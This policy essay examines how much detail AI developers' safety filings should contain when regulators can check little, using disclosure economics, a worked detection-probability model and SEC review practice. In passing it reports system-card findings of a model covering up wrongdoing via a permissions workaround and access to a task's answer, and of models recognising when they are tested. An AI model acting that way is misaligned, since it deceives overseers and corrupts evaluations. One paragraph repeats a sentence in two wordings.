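# How Much Detail AI Safety Filings Should Carry When Regulators Cannot Read Everything

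## The problem of safety filings that nobody can check

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require companies that build the most capable AI models to report to governments and the public on the dangers of those models. The offices that receive the reports have few staff who could rerun a test or judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Developers also decide, within wide limits, how much detail to supply. A developer can therefore comply fully and leave the government hardly better informed.

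Two of Anthropic's system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, mark the ends of the range of detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states in one sentence of its executive summary that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) "is low". A regulator who received only that sentence would have no test to repeat and no number to dispute. Even a ban on false statements, which California has, would be little use against it, because nobody can show that "low" is false.

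By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, runs to more than 240 pages. The verdict that catastrophic risks "remain low" comes on page 14, and an account of rare, reckless actions begins on page 54. The cases of covered-up wrongdoing do not appear until page 127. One involves a workaround to the model's permissions, and another its access to the correct answer to a task. Anthropic did not hide any of this, and the introduction warns that the model's rare misaligned actions can be very concerning. But a developer with worse motives could have left out that warning and still filed a document just as complete.

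Very few people read AI safety documents closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is one of them, and he reviews new system cards at length. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he put that card at 319 pages and admitted that he skipped parts of it and skimmed what had changed little since the last one. Reading all 319 pages at five minutes a page would take about 27 hours, not including any time to check the claims.

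### Vagueness and burying

How much a regulator learns from a filing depends first on its review capacity, the amount of competent checking it can do in a given time. That capacity depends on skill, tools and access as well as staff numbers. Two engineers who can run the model may have more review capacity than ten lawyers who can't.

Granularity is how finely a filing breaks down what it reports, from one overall statement to every test and record. Many documents fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims, each with its own pages of support. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

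Strategic granularity is choosing a filing's level of detail based on what the reader will be able to check. It can take the form of vagueness, which is reporting so generally that nobody can show any statement to be false, or burying, which is reporting so much that the reader is unlikely to find the damaging item. Both lower the detection probability, the chance that someone finds a false or missing statement. This effect can be written as a simple formula, but motive is much harder to establish. Outsiders cannot tell a scrupulous developer's 300-page filing from one meant to hide something, so a rule that punished only deliberate burying would probably catch very little.

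Coarse risk labels convey little. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers cannot tell from the labels whether the risk doubled or went up tenfold.

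A long filing can still be vague on the point that matters. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored transcripts for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, against 36% for Opus 5.5. A score that high means that signals inside the model tied the awareness to a concrete choice. These figures are precise, but the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the other safety results make the model look safer than it is.

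### What developers file, and about which dangers

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models, and laws identify them by computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have the heavier duties. They must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, which can be included in a system card.

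Developers largely decide what goes into a system card. The Mythos Preview card opens with the decision on whether to release the model, then covers tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or could automate AI research. It spends seven pages on cybersecurity and about ninety on the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its makers intend. It then covers the model's possible welfare, its scores on standard benchmarks, and staff impressions, with an appendix on ordinary harms such as bias and child safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) serves the same purpose but covers safeguards first and then misuse, so a regulator who has learned where to find things in one company's document has to learn again for the other's.

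The word "catastrophic" has a narrower meaning in California's law than in ordinary speech. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind. The model must have

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
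- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both a certain scale of harm and one of the listed kinds of conduct, so a model that escapes control and harms nobody does not meet it, and neither does a billion-dollar loss caused some other way. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, presents the harms and the conduct as alternatives, so that evading control would seem to be enough. If a careful summary of a short public definition can leave out this requirement, a summary of a long confidential risk assessment can leave out much more, and its readers will have no original to compare it with.

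### The case for transparency with verification

Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The report gave California's legislators an argument that starts from a shortage of information. On average, 14 major developers scored 47% in a 2024 index for openness about risks, 31% for openness about what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

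Some industries have disclosed less than they knew. US cigarette packs first had to carry a warning in 1966, a single line saying that smoking might be hazardous to health. The companies had lobbied for that line in place of something stronger, though their own research had already confirmed the harm. The warning was true but so vague that it conveyed almost nothing of what the manufacturers knew. Similarly, ExxonMobil publicly called global warming projections speculative while its own researchers were making them with 63 to 83% accuracy.

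Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure is necessary but "often insufficient", and that someone other than the company must be able to verify it, an approach they call "trust but verify". In their view, outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than any company's own team and have no commercial ties to the developer. These evaluators need legal protection, because developers' terms of service often let a company ban people who probe its models for flaws. Bommasani and colleagues lean toward disclosing information to the public, partly because government resources are limited and partly because journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harm. They accept that some material should go only to an agency or a certified auditor.

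They also answer two objections. The first is that transparency compromises security and trade secrets. They reply that the industry now discloses so little that it could disclose more without giving up much of either. The second is "transparency washing", the worry that disclosure becomes a substitute for change. They reply that publication lets many more people watch the industry, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use the information they receive.

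The history is good evidence that companies conceal risks when nobody checks. It is weaker evidence that outside checking would have prevented the damage. That is a claim about what might have happened, and the paper says only that checking "could have" helped. The paper also argues that disclosure adds little burden because companies already produce most of the information for their own use. This accounts for the work of writing filings but not the work of reading them, which falls on the small office. The paper does call for "legible" disclosures and for reporting that favors information someone can act on, but it does not estimate how much work the reading would take.

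### Three regimes and a test

Three kinds of regime try to get detail to someone who can use it. Under confidential deposit, the developer files detailed material with an authority that keeps it from the public. In California's limited version, large frontier developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and the summary is exempt from public-records requests. Tiered disclosure gives different audiences more or less detailed versions of the same information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting only government see how a company trains its models, while other developers and independent experts would see the material on risks and safeguards. Under third-party verification, a body other than the filer or the regulator checks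 the filer's claims. For example, the evaluation group METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model and some company information, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off.

Real oversight, under any of these regimes, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Who reads the detail?
2. Can that reader tell true from false?
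3. What follows from a finding?
4. Can outsiders see that all this happened?

A regime can do well on some of these and fail completely on others. Public system cards have readers, and anyone can see what Mowshowitz concludes from them. But someone with only the card can't check whether the published results are right, so Mowshowitz can only point out that a conclusion doesn't follow from them. A blogger also can't order a company to do anything. Publicity sometimes brings quick results. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) describes how Anthropic apologized two days after releasing a model with undisclosed limits on its usefulness for AI development, once critics had called them "secret sabotage". Those limits hurt the company's own users, who had a reason to complain at once. No group has the same immediate reason to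 complain about a flaw in an assessment of some future catastrophe.

A confidential deposit tends to have the opposite profile. The authority may have the power to act, but outsiders have only its word that anyone opened the file. Kolt and colleagues list what a government recipient would need: secure information handling, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They call the combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow. Competence corresponds to the test's question about telling true from false, and authority to its question about consequences. Independence is harder for outsiders to confirm, which is a large part of why the test includes visibility.

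### Why securities and drugs are the comparison

AI filings are too new to have much of a record, so evidence on which regimes work has to come mostly from other fields. The best sources are securities and drug regulation. US listed companies have filed reports with a federal regulator since the 1930s, and drug makers have had to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug since 1938. Reviewers in both fields have long had more to read than they had time for. Because the filings go back decades, researchers have been able to measure what reviewers catch, what they miss, and what changes when the rules change.

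The comparison with securities regulation is imperfect because a securities regulator has thousands of companies to review, while there are only a few frontier AI developers. An AI office could in principle read every page they send, so it is more likely to lack skill and access than time.

Frequent model releases make the office's job harder. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic alone published at least five system cards, and a reviewer who spent three months on one would often be commenting on a model the company had already replaced.

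I think the lack of settled tests is the most serious difference, because it affects whether even a diligent reader can tell true claims from false ones.

The most serious difference is probably the lack of settled tests, because it limits what even a careful reader can establish. The sponsor of a drug trial normally names the main outcome in advance, so a reviewer can see whether the drug met it. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues described the available evaluation techniques in mid-2025 as "nascent and ad hoc", and thresholds still depend heavily on judgment. In one biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the expert teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but complained that the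 company gathers data and then goes by "vibes", and asked what number would have crossed the line. Evaluation awareness makes matters worse, because a model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested. Even a regulator with unlimited time to read would need to know what result would have changed the developer's decision, and the developer may never have written that down.

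## How the level of detail changes what a reviewer can catch

An understaffed regulator would have an easy job if developers volunteered everything that mattered. According to economists' unraveling argument, a company would do so as long as lying is banned and the reader is suspicious of omissions.

### When silence gives a filer away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller may label the box with a minimum or leave it unlabeled, but may not lie. A buyer who sees a box labeled "at least six" can work out that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that an unlabeled box is empty.

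A seller with a full box of 100 apples says so, because a vaguer label would lower the price. Buyers then know that a box without that label holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by saying so. The same logic applies to a seller with 98, and so on down to the empty box, whose seller gains nothing from a label. Every seller, including those with bad news, ends up revealing the truth without any law requiring it.

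*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavorable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom also named a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator as an example of the same kind of game.

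Applied to AI, the argument predicts that developers will stop using risk labels such as "low". A regulator would read "low" as the highest risk that anyone could honestly call low, so a developer with a lower estimate would publish the number. Anthropic has kept its labels, so some of the argument's conditions probably do not hold. At least five look doubtful for AI safety filings.

1. Anyone can verify a statement cheaply. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but nobody can test a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is Grossman's example, because "best" has no agreed meaning. Neither does "low".
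2. The reader can tell when the filer is holding something back. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An AI regulator rarely knows which tests a developer ran, so a withheld result looks the same as a test that never took place.
3. The reader can take in everything. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can absorb only some of the data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favorable items that will fit. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown, but never learns what they are.
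4. Both sides agree on what counts as good news. More apples are always better. But if a model scores badly on a test of weapons knowledge, the model may be safe or the testers may have failed to draw out what it knows.
5. Suspicion costs the filer something. A suspicious buyer pays less. California's law does not make a model's release depend on state approval, so an office that suspects the worst has no sale to refuse.

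The argument also depends on readers being as suspicious as the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory game where a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld less favorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers were not skeptical enough about silence, so unraveling stopped partway. Professional reviewers might learn to be warier, but only if they later found out what silent filers had hidden, and an office that reviews assessments of future catastrophes will seldom learn this.

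Grossman suggested warranties for cases where quality is too hard to verify. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see when it breaks down, so a seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead of describing the workmanship. Warranties would suit ordinary software faults but would be much less useful against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

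### Why an interested filer reports coarsely

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on this kind of communication into two families. In the first, which Grossman and Milgrom started, people can withhold information but can't lie. The second began with Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and deals with talk that nobody can verify. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

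An example with assumed numbers shows why a regulator can't rely on exact figures. Suppose a model's true risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants safeguards to match the risk, but the developer wants them 0.1 lighter. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would start adding 0.1, the developer would lower its figure further, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

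Developers that would misstate an exact risk figure may still report truthfully when given only two labels. Suppose risk runs from 0 to 1 and a developer wants safeguards 0.1 lighter than the regulator would choose. "Low" means a risk below 0.7 and "high" a risk above it. The regulator responds with safeguards at the middle of each interval, 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants safeguards of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the labels. Developers with lower risk prefer "low" and those with higher risk prefer "high", so all of them report truthfully. But "low" covers 70% of the range. If developers wanted safeguards only 0.02 lighter, truthful reporting would be possible with up to five labels. If they wanted them at least 0.25 lighter, no label would carry any information.

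So a developer can describe its risks vaguely in good faith. A coarse label may be the most that a company with a stake in the outcome can credibly tell someone who can't check its claims. Requiring developers to report risk to two decimal places would not help by itself, since the extra digits would be no more believable than the label.

Real filers fall between the two families, because false statements are illegal but seldom caught. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied a sender who can talk freely but also sends messages that are costly to falsify. As that cost shrinks, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to that of pure talk. A ban on false statements therefore does little if an office can hardly enforce it. Its effect depends on the chance of catching a lie and the penalty for it.

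### Checking one claim out of several

A regulator that can check only some of the evidence has to decide which part to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one of the two facts a speaker relies on. For example, a job applicant describes two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one of the former bosses.

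Suppose each of the applicant's two jobs earns a score between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the employer should hire only if the scores add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores the applicant's account, checks the first job and hires anyone who scored at least one half on it, the decision will be wrong a quarter of the time. Asking for both scores and checking one at random is no better. But if the employer lets the applicant choose which job's score to prove and requires at least two thirds, the error rate falls to one sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein show that no rule has a lower error rate.

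Random checks work better in some other cases. Suppose there are three yes-or-no facts and the request is justified if at least two are true. The best rule is to ask the speaker to name two that are true and then check one of those at random, which gives an error rate of 3/16. The best rule without randomness has an error rate of 1/4.

Some errors are also unavoidable under any questioning strategy. Suppose the employer wants only people who did well in both jobs, and there are three applicants, one who did well in both, one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second. Under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision about these three people add up to at least 1. For any single check that would satisfy the employer about the applicant who did well in both, one of the other two could pass by telling the same story.

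A safety argument usually resembles this last case, because its conclusion holds only if every claim it depends on holds. In the hiring example, inviting applicants to prove their better job would get both of the half-qualified people hired, which makes two errors. Checking one job at random would let each of them through half the time, for an average of one error, which is the minimum. This suggests that the regulator should choose which claims to check, and should do so after the developer has filed.

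Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the listener cannot punish a lie, so every unqualified applicant has a reason to lie. The listener can only limit the number of mistakes. Fines would change this because they can deter some people from lying.

### When filers send too much

None of these models explains why a filer would send 2,000 pages. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, found a reason in how US agencies write regulations. Her 2010 article, *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defines information capture as using excessive information, and the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulatory decision. The article focuses on the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances, where an interest group can get its way by wearing the other participants down until they give up, even if it hasn't won the argument.

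Wagner traces the problem to "filter failure", the law's failure to make participants process the information they submit. People who want a reader to understand them normally cut their material down, but participants in US rulemaking have an incentive to add more, because the agency must consider all the input it receives and they lose nothing by submitting extra. Groups with less money then drop out because they can't afford to keep reading, and the agency loses people who might have pointed out what mattered. Wagner stresses that an agency can suffer information capture even if its staff resist pressure and the companies involved are not trying to manipulate anyone.

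The parallel with AI filings is not exact, because an office that receives a risk report does not have to answer every point in it, while an agency writing a rule may have to. But the AI office is worse off in another way. The process Wagner describes starts with opposing groups and gradually loses them, but a confidential risk assessment never has an opposing reader.

Wagner's proposed remedies include filtering what participants may submit and setting the dominant interests against each other, so that competitors sort through the excess information. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to show some safety material to other developers could have a similar effect. Rivals have the skill to find weak claims, though they may hesitate to criticize practices they share.

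Wagner's argument is mainly legal, but an experiment supports part of it. In the laboratory study *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report their private information truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. In a simple model, senders would gain nothing from complexity, but they chose complex reports more than half the time and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes when assessing those reports.

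Statistical analysis of the experiment suggests two possible causes of the mistakes, which call for different remedies. Receivers may have been naive about why senders made reports complicated, in which case a warning could help. Or they may have been overconfident about their ability to work through the complexity, in which case a limit on complexity would probably help more than a warning. The experiment didn't measure how large the effect would be among trained reviewers, but it shows that compulsory, truthful disclosure can still mislead.

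### A worked example

A simple formula can combine vagueness, burying and review capacity. Suppose that a filing contains one false claim, which is equally likely to be any of the claims in it. The detection probability is then

D = min(1, k/n) × v

Here n is the number of claims in the filing and k is the number of checks the regulator can make, so min(1, k/n) is the share of claims the regulator can check, capped at 100%. The last term, v, is the chance that checking the false claim exposes it. A vague claim has a low v because there is little in it to test.

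The table gives an example in which all the numbers are assumed and the regulator can make 20 checks. The last row describes a key-claim index, a short list of the claims a filing depends on, each linked to its evidence. The filer is answerable for the index.

| Filing | Claims (n) | Chance a check exposes the false claim (v) | Share of claims checked | Detection probability (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
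| Vague | 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Buried | 2,000 | 0.95 | 1% | 0.0095 |
| Key-claim index with full file | 50 | 0.95 | 40% | 0.38 |

The regulator reads every claim in the vague filing and still has only a 5% chance of catching the false one. In the buried filing, checking the false claim would almost always expose it, but the regulator checks only 20 of the 2,000 claims. The index does best because the regulator chooses among 50 items, as with the medium filing, but can follow each one to the evidence in the full file.

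The benefit of extra staff depends heavily on the type of filing. If the regulator could make 40 checks, detection would rise from 0.38 to 0.76 with the index and from 0.24 to 0.48 with the medium filing. The buried filing would reach only 0.019, and the vague one would stay at 0.05 because the regulator had already checked all of it. A government that hires more reviewers without changing what companies file could end up paying for almost no improvement in detection.

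### Adding a fine

Detection matters to a developer only if something follows from it. Suppose that the fine for a false statement is $1 million, the most that California's law allows for a violation. A developer that cares only about money complies if its gain from hiding the problem is smaller than the expected fine, D × $1 million. The expected fine is

- $9,500 for the buried filing,
- $50,000 for the vague filing,
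- $240,000 for the medium filing, and
- $380,000 for the key-claim index.

These sums are small for companies of this size. A company at California's $500 million revenue threshold takes in $380,000 in less than seven hours. To deter a developer that would gain $10 million from hiding a problem, the fine would have to exceed about $26 million with the index and about $1 billion with the buried filing. Larger fines can partly substitute for better filings, but no plausible fine makes up for a detection probability below 1%.

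The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation, all of which could cost much more than the fine. But those losses, like the fine, depend on detection, and they also depend on the finding becoming public. If the regulator keeps the finding confidential, the fine may be most of what the developer stands to lose.

### Adding an auditor

Now suppose that an outside auditor can check all 50 claims in the index but reports only half of what it finds, because it is reluctant to embarrass the clients who pay it. The auditor has a 0.95 probability of finding the false claim, so the probability that it reports the claim is 0.475, compared with 0.38 for the regulator.

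If the auditor and the regulator catch false claims independently, the probability that both miss the false claim is 0.525 × 0.62, or about 0.33. Together they catch it about 67% of the time, and the expected fine rises to about $670,000. Independence is a generous assumption, though. If the regulator caught only false claims that the auditor would have reported anyway, the combined detection rate would stay at 47.5%.

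The auditor also has to be reasonably honest to be a worthwhile replacement for the regulator. With these numbers, an auditor that reports 40% of what it finds is exactly as good as the regulator working alone. If the auditor reports less and the regulator stops checking because an audit exists, the review gets worse. An auditor that sees only the vague filing would add only 0.025, raising the combined figure from 0.05 to about 0.07. To do better, it would need access to the records behind the filing.

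The formula treats the filing as fixed, but a developer might file differently if it knew an auditor was coming. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to a receiver with some information of its own, and showed that this can make the sender's reports less informative. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, a receiver can be worse off with more senders or better outside information, because each sender may disclose less. A developer might similarly cut its filing back, reasoning that the auditor would cover the rest. A government that adds audits should therefore not relax its filing requirement.

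### Spreading checks or concentrating them

In this model, a regulator that cannot fully check every filing does not raise average detection by fully checking a few chosen at random. Suppose ten developers each file an index of 50 claims and the regulator can make 200 checks in all. If it spreads them evenly, each filing gets 20 checks and a detection probability of 0.38. If it picks four filings at random and checks all 50 claims in each, the probability is 0.95 for those four and zero for the other six, which again averages 0.38.

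Each check adds the same amount to detection, whichever filing it is spent on, until every claim in that filing has been checked. Concentrating checks beyond that point would lower average detection. With 100 checks on each of two filings, half the checks would have nothing left to test, and the average would fall to 0.19. Developers that care only about the expected fine would behave the same whether the regulator spread its checks evenly or fully examined four filings chosen by lottery, as long as nobody knew in advance which filings it would choose.

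Several changes to the assumptions would favor concentration. The most realistic is that reviewers need a fixed amount of time to get to know each model. If this took 10 checks' worth of time per filing, spreading the checks evenly would leave 10 useful checks per filing and an average detection of 0.19. Examining four filings thoroughly would leave 40 useful checks each and an average of about 0.30. Concentration would also help if reviewers who had seen many claims could catch contradictions between them, which would raise v, or if reviewers had reason to suspect some filings more than others and did not have to choose at random.

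Other changes would favor spreading checks across all filings. If a dishonest filing contains three false claims and finding one is enough, twenty checks on every filing would catch about 77% of dishonest filings. Four full examinations would catch only about 40%, because the filings not selected would go unchecked. Careless companies probably make several errors each, so a regulator facing them has good reason to check every filing. A few deep examinations may work better against a company that hides a single carefully chosen fact, especially if learning about each model takes a long time.

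### How far the assumptions hold

The values of v are invented, and the ranking of the filings depends partly on how many checks the office can make. With 20 checks, the buried filing is much worse than the vague one. It becomes better than the vague one at a little over 105 checks, and at about 1,260 it overtakes the medium filing, which can never exceed 0.60. Very detailed filings suit a regulator with a great deal of capacity, which most AI offices don't have.

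The formula also assumes that every check takes the same time. Following a claim through raw test logs probably takes longer than reading a summary of it. If a check on the full file took four times as long, the regulator could make only 5 of them, and detection with the index would fall to 0.095, well below detection with the medium filing. The index gives better detection than the medium filing only if its checks take less than about 1.6 times as long. The evidence behind each item therefore has to be easy to open, run and understand, and a link to a folder of unlabeled files would not be enough.

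The assumption that the false claim is placed at random is also optimistic. A developer that wanted to hide something would put it where reviewers seldom look, or leave it off the index. Omission from the index is the larger danger, since Milgrom's result for a reader with limited capacity predicts that the filer will show its most favorable items. The regulator could guard against this by reserving some checks to search the full file for important claims that the index omits. If it reserved 5 of its 20 checks, the chance of detecting a false claim on the index would fall from 0.38 to 0.285. That reduction may be worth accepting, because otherwise a developer could best avoid detection by leaving a false claim off the index.

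One objection to the whole model is that the regulator could treat vagueness as guilt, as Grossman's buyers do, and penalize every vague filing without having to find a false claim in it. Filers would then no longer benefit from being vague.

The reply is partly right where a company needs the regulator's permission, because the agency can withhold approval until it gets a clear answer. It is weaker where the agency can only impose fines. Some vague filers have nothing to hide and simply don't know the answer, which is common in a field without settled tests. If one vague filer in ten were hiding something, penalizing all of them would punish nine innocent companies for each guilty one, and a court would probably want more proof than a vague filing. A rule that targeted only vagueness would also push dishonest filers toward burying problems in detail. In the example, a company that switched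 from five vague claims to 2,000 detailed ones would lower its probability of detection to 0.0095.

A fixed list of questions lets the regulator be skeptical without guessing at motives. If the law specifies which claims every developer must address, anyone can see a missing answer, and the regulator can penalize the omission itself. The regulator can then tell when a developer has held something back, which is the condition in Milgrom's argument that AI filings most clearly lack. The questions would have to require more than a label, though, or developers could answer every one with "low". For each claim, developers should have to report what test they ran, what they found, and what result would have led them to a different conclusion.

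## Company annual reports and the reviewers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock and bond markets, has long received more filings than its staff can check. Every listed American company files an annual report, called a Form 10-K, that contains its audited accounts, describes its business and risks, and gives management's explanation of the year's results. The report becomes public as soon as the company files it, without prior approval from the SEC.

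SEC staff reviewed none of the energy company Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the SEC to review each company at least once every three years.

### How a review works

The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance divides companies among nine industry offices. The Act lists factors that call for more frequent review, including a recent correction of the accounts, a volatile share price and large size. The division keeps its other selection criteria secret so that companies can't predict when they will be reviewed. However, a former employee cited in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) said that staff generally review large companies every year and small ones every third year. A small company that has just been reviewed can therefore expect not to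 be reviewed again for a while.

According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), staff may read the whole filing, only the financial statements and related discussion, or only one or more specific items, such as how the company counts its revenue. Full reviews are rare. The SEC Office of Inspector General's audit *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025) found that two of the nine offices, one of them the office for life sciences, completed no full review of an annual report in fiscal years 2023 and 2024.

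A reviewer who finds something unclear or doubtful sends the company a comment letter, asking for an explanation, an amended filing or different wording next year. Many reviews end without a letter. The company normally has ten days to answer, and the exchange can take several rounds. Reviewers work from the filing and the company's replies and do not examine its books. The SEC publishes the letters and replies no sooner than 20 business days after the review closes.

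### Fewer than 300 reviewers

More than 7,400 companies file regular reports with the SEC. At the start of 2025, its review program had 299 employees, mostly accountants and lawyers, and 27 of them had left or agreed to leave by that August. In the two fiscal years the inspector general examined, staff completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports and 3,352 of filings for share offerings, mergers and similar transactions. That comes to about 11 annual reports and five or six transaction filings per employee per year.

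Reading time does not explain such a low number. A typical annual report in 2013 had nearly 50,000 words, which takes about three hours and twenty minutes to read at an ordinary speed. If the remaining 272 employees divided up one report from each of the 7,400 companies, each employee would finish reading in a little over two working weeks. Most of the effort must go into working out whether the accounting is right, writing to the companies and judging their replies. An AI office with only a handful of filings would face the same work on each one.

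Reviews of annual reports also compete with more urgent work. A company selling new shares generally has to wait for the SEC to declare its registration statement effective, so it presses for an answer, while nobody is waiting for the review of an annual report. When more than 800 companies went public in 2020 and 2021, SEC staff probably put off discretionary reviews of annual reports to handle them, according to Deloitte's *A Roadmap to SEC Comment Letter Considerations, Including Industry Insights*. Consistent with this, the number of letter exchanges about periodic reports fell from 1,485 in 2016 to 545 in 2021, then recovered to 1,074 in 2023 and was 975 in 2024 (Jenkins 2026, *Corp Fin Comment Trends*).

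The same thing happened after the government shutdown of autumn 2025. More than 1,000 registration statements had piled up by the time staff returned on November 13, and the division paused its compulsory reviews of annual reports to clear the backlog, according to *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee, 2026), which reported from a conference where staff spoke. The division has since restarted the reviews and says it will meet the three-year rule, with fewer reviews than in earlier years. The law sets how often staff must review filings but lets them decide how thoroughly, so a regulator can meet this kind of rule with very shallow reviews.

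Jenkins (2025), in *SEC Review*, gives 423 exchanges for 2025, but the SEC had not yet published many of the later letters. A group of law professors calling itself the Shadow SEC blamed staff cuts for a "dramatic" decline. Jenkins also quotes a more cautious researcher, who noted that outsiders can't see how many reviews took place or how staff decided whether a problem deserved a letter. The professors' explanation is plausible, since the inspector general found that a larger workforce generally completes more reviews, but the number of published letters is a poor measure of review while publication is running late.

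The pressure on staff is unlikely to ease soon. Government auditors found that the SEC's whole workforce shrank by 18% in the year to September 2025 (PYMNTS, *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump*). For fiscal year 2027 the agency asked Congress for $1.9 billion, 11% less than its previous request (Holland & Knight, *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut*, 2026).

### What busy reviewers miss

Gunny and Hermis studied reviewers' workload using the dates when companies' financial years end. More than 70% of the companies in their sample ended their financial year in December, so their reports reached the SEC at about the same time. The sample covered 26,620 annual reports for 2005 to 2013, of which 7,386 drew a comment letter. An outsider can't tell a report that nobody reviewed from one that passed review without comment, so Gunny and Hermis jointly estimated the probability that staff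 reviewed a report and the probability that a reviewed report drew a letter. They also allowed for company size, industry, debt and other differences between December companies and the rest.

Reviewers were about 1.6 percentage points less likely to send a letter in the busy season, a modest drop given that 28% of reports drew one. The letters they did send were more serious, so busy staff seem to have dropped the smaller matters first. The odds that a letter led to a restatement, a formal correction of published accounts, were about 26% higher for December companies, and the odds that it raised a question about revenue were about 12% higher.

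Gunny and Hermis then looked for serious problems that the busy reviewers had overlooked. In 16,249 reports that staff had probably reviewed, they counted the restatements that did not come from a comment letter. December companies had no more of these than other companies. This is encouraging, but it covers only errors that somebody eventually found.

The busy season also slowed the letters down. On average, the first letter came 152 days after a filing. The model's estimate of the busy-season delay is 47 days, but that is for a hypothetical company with zero on every other measure, including the logarithm of its market value. The delay is shorter for larger companies. Allowing for size alone, it is about 25 days for a company worth $100 million and 14 days for one worth $1 billion.

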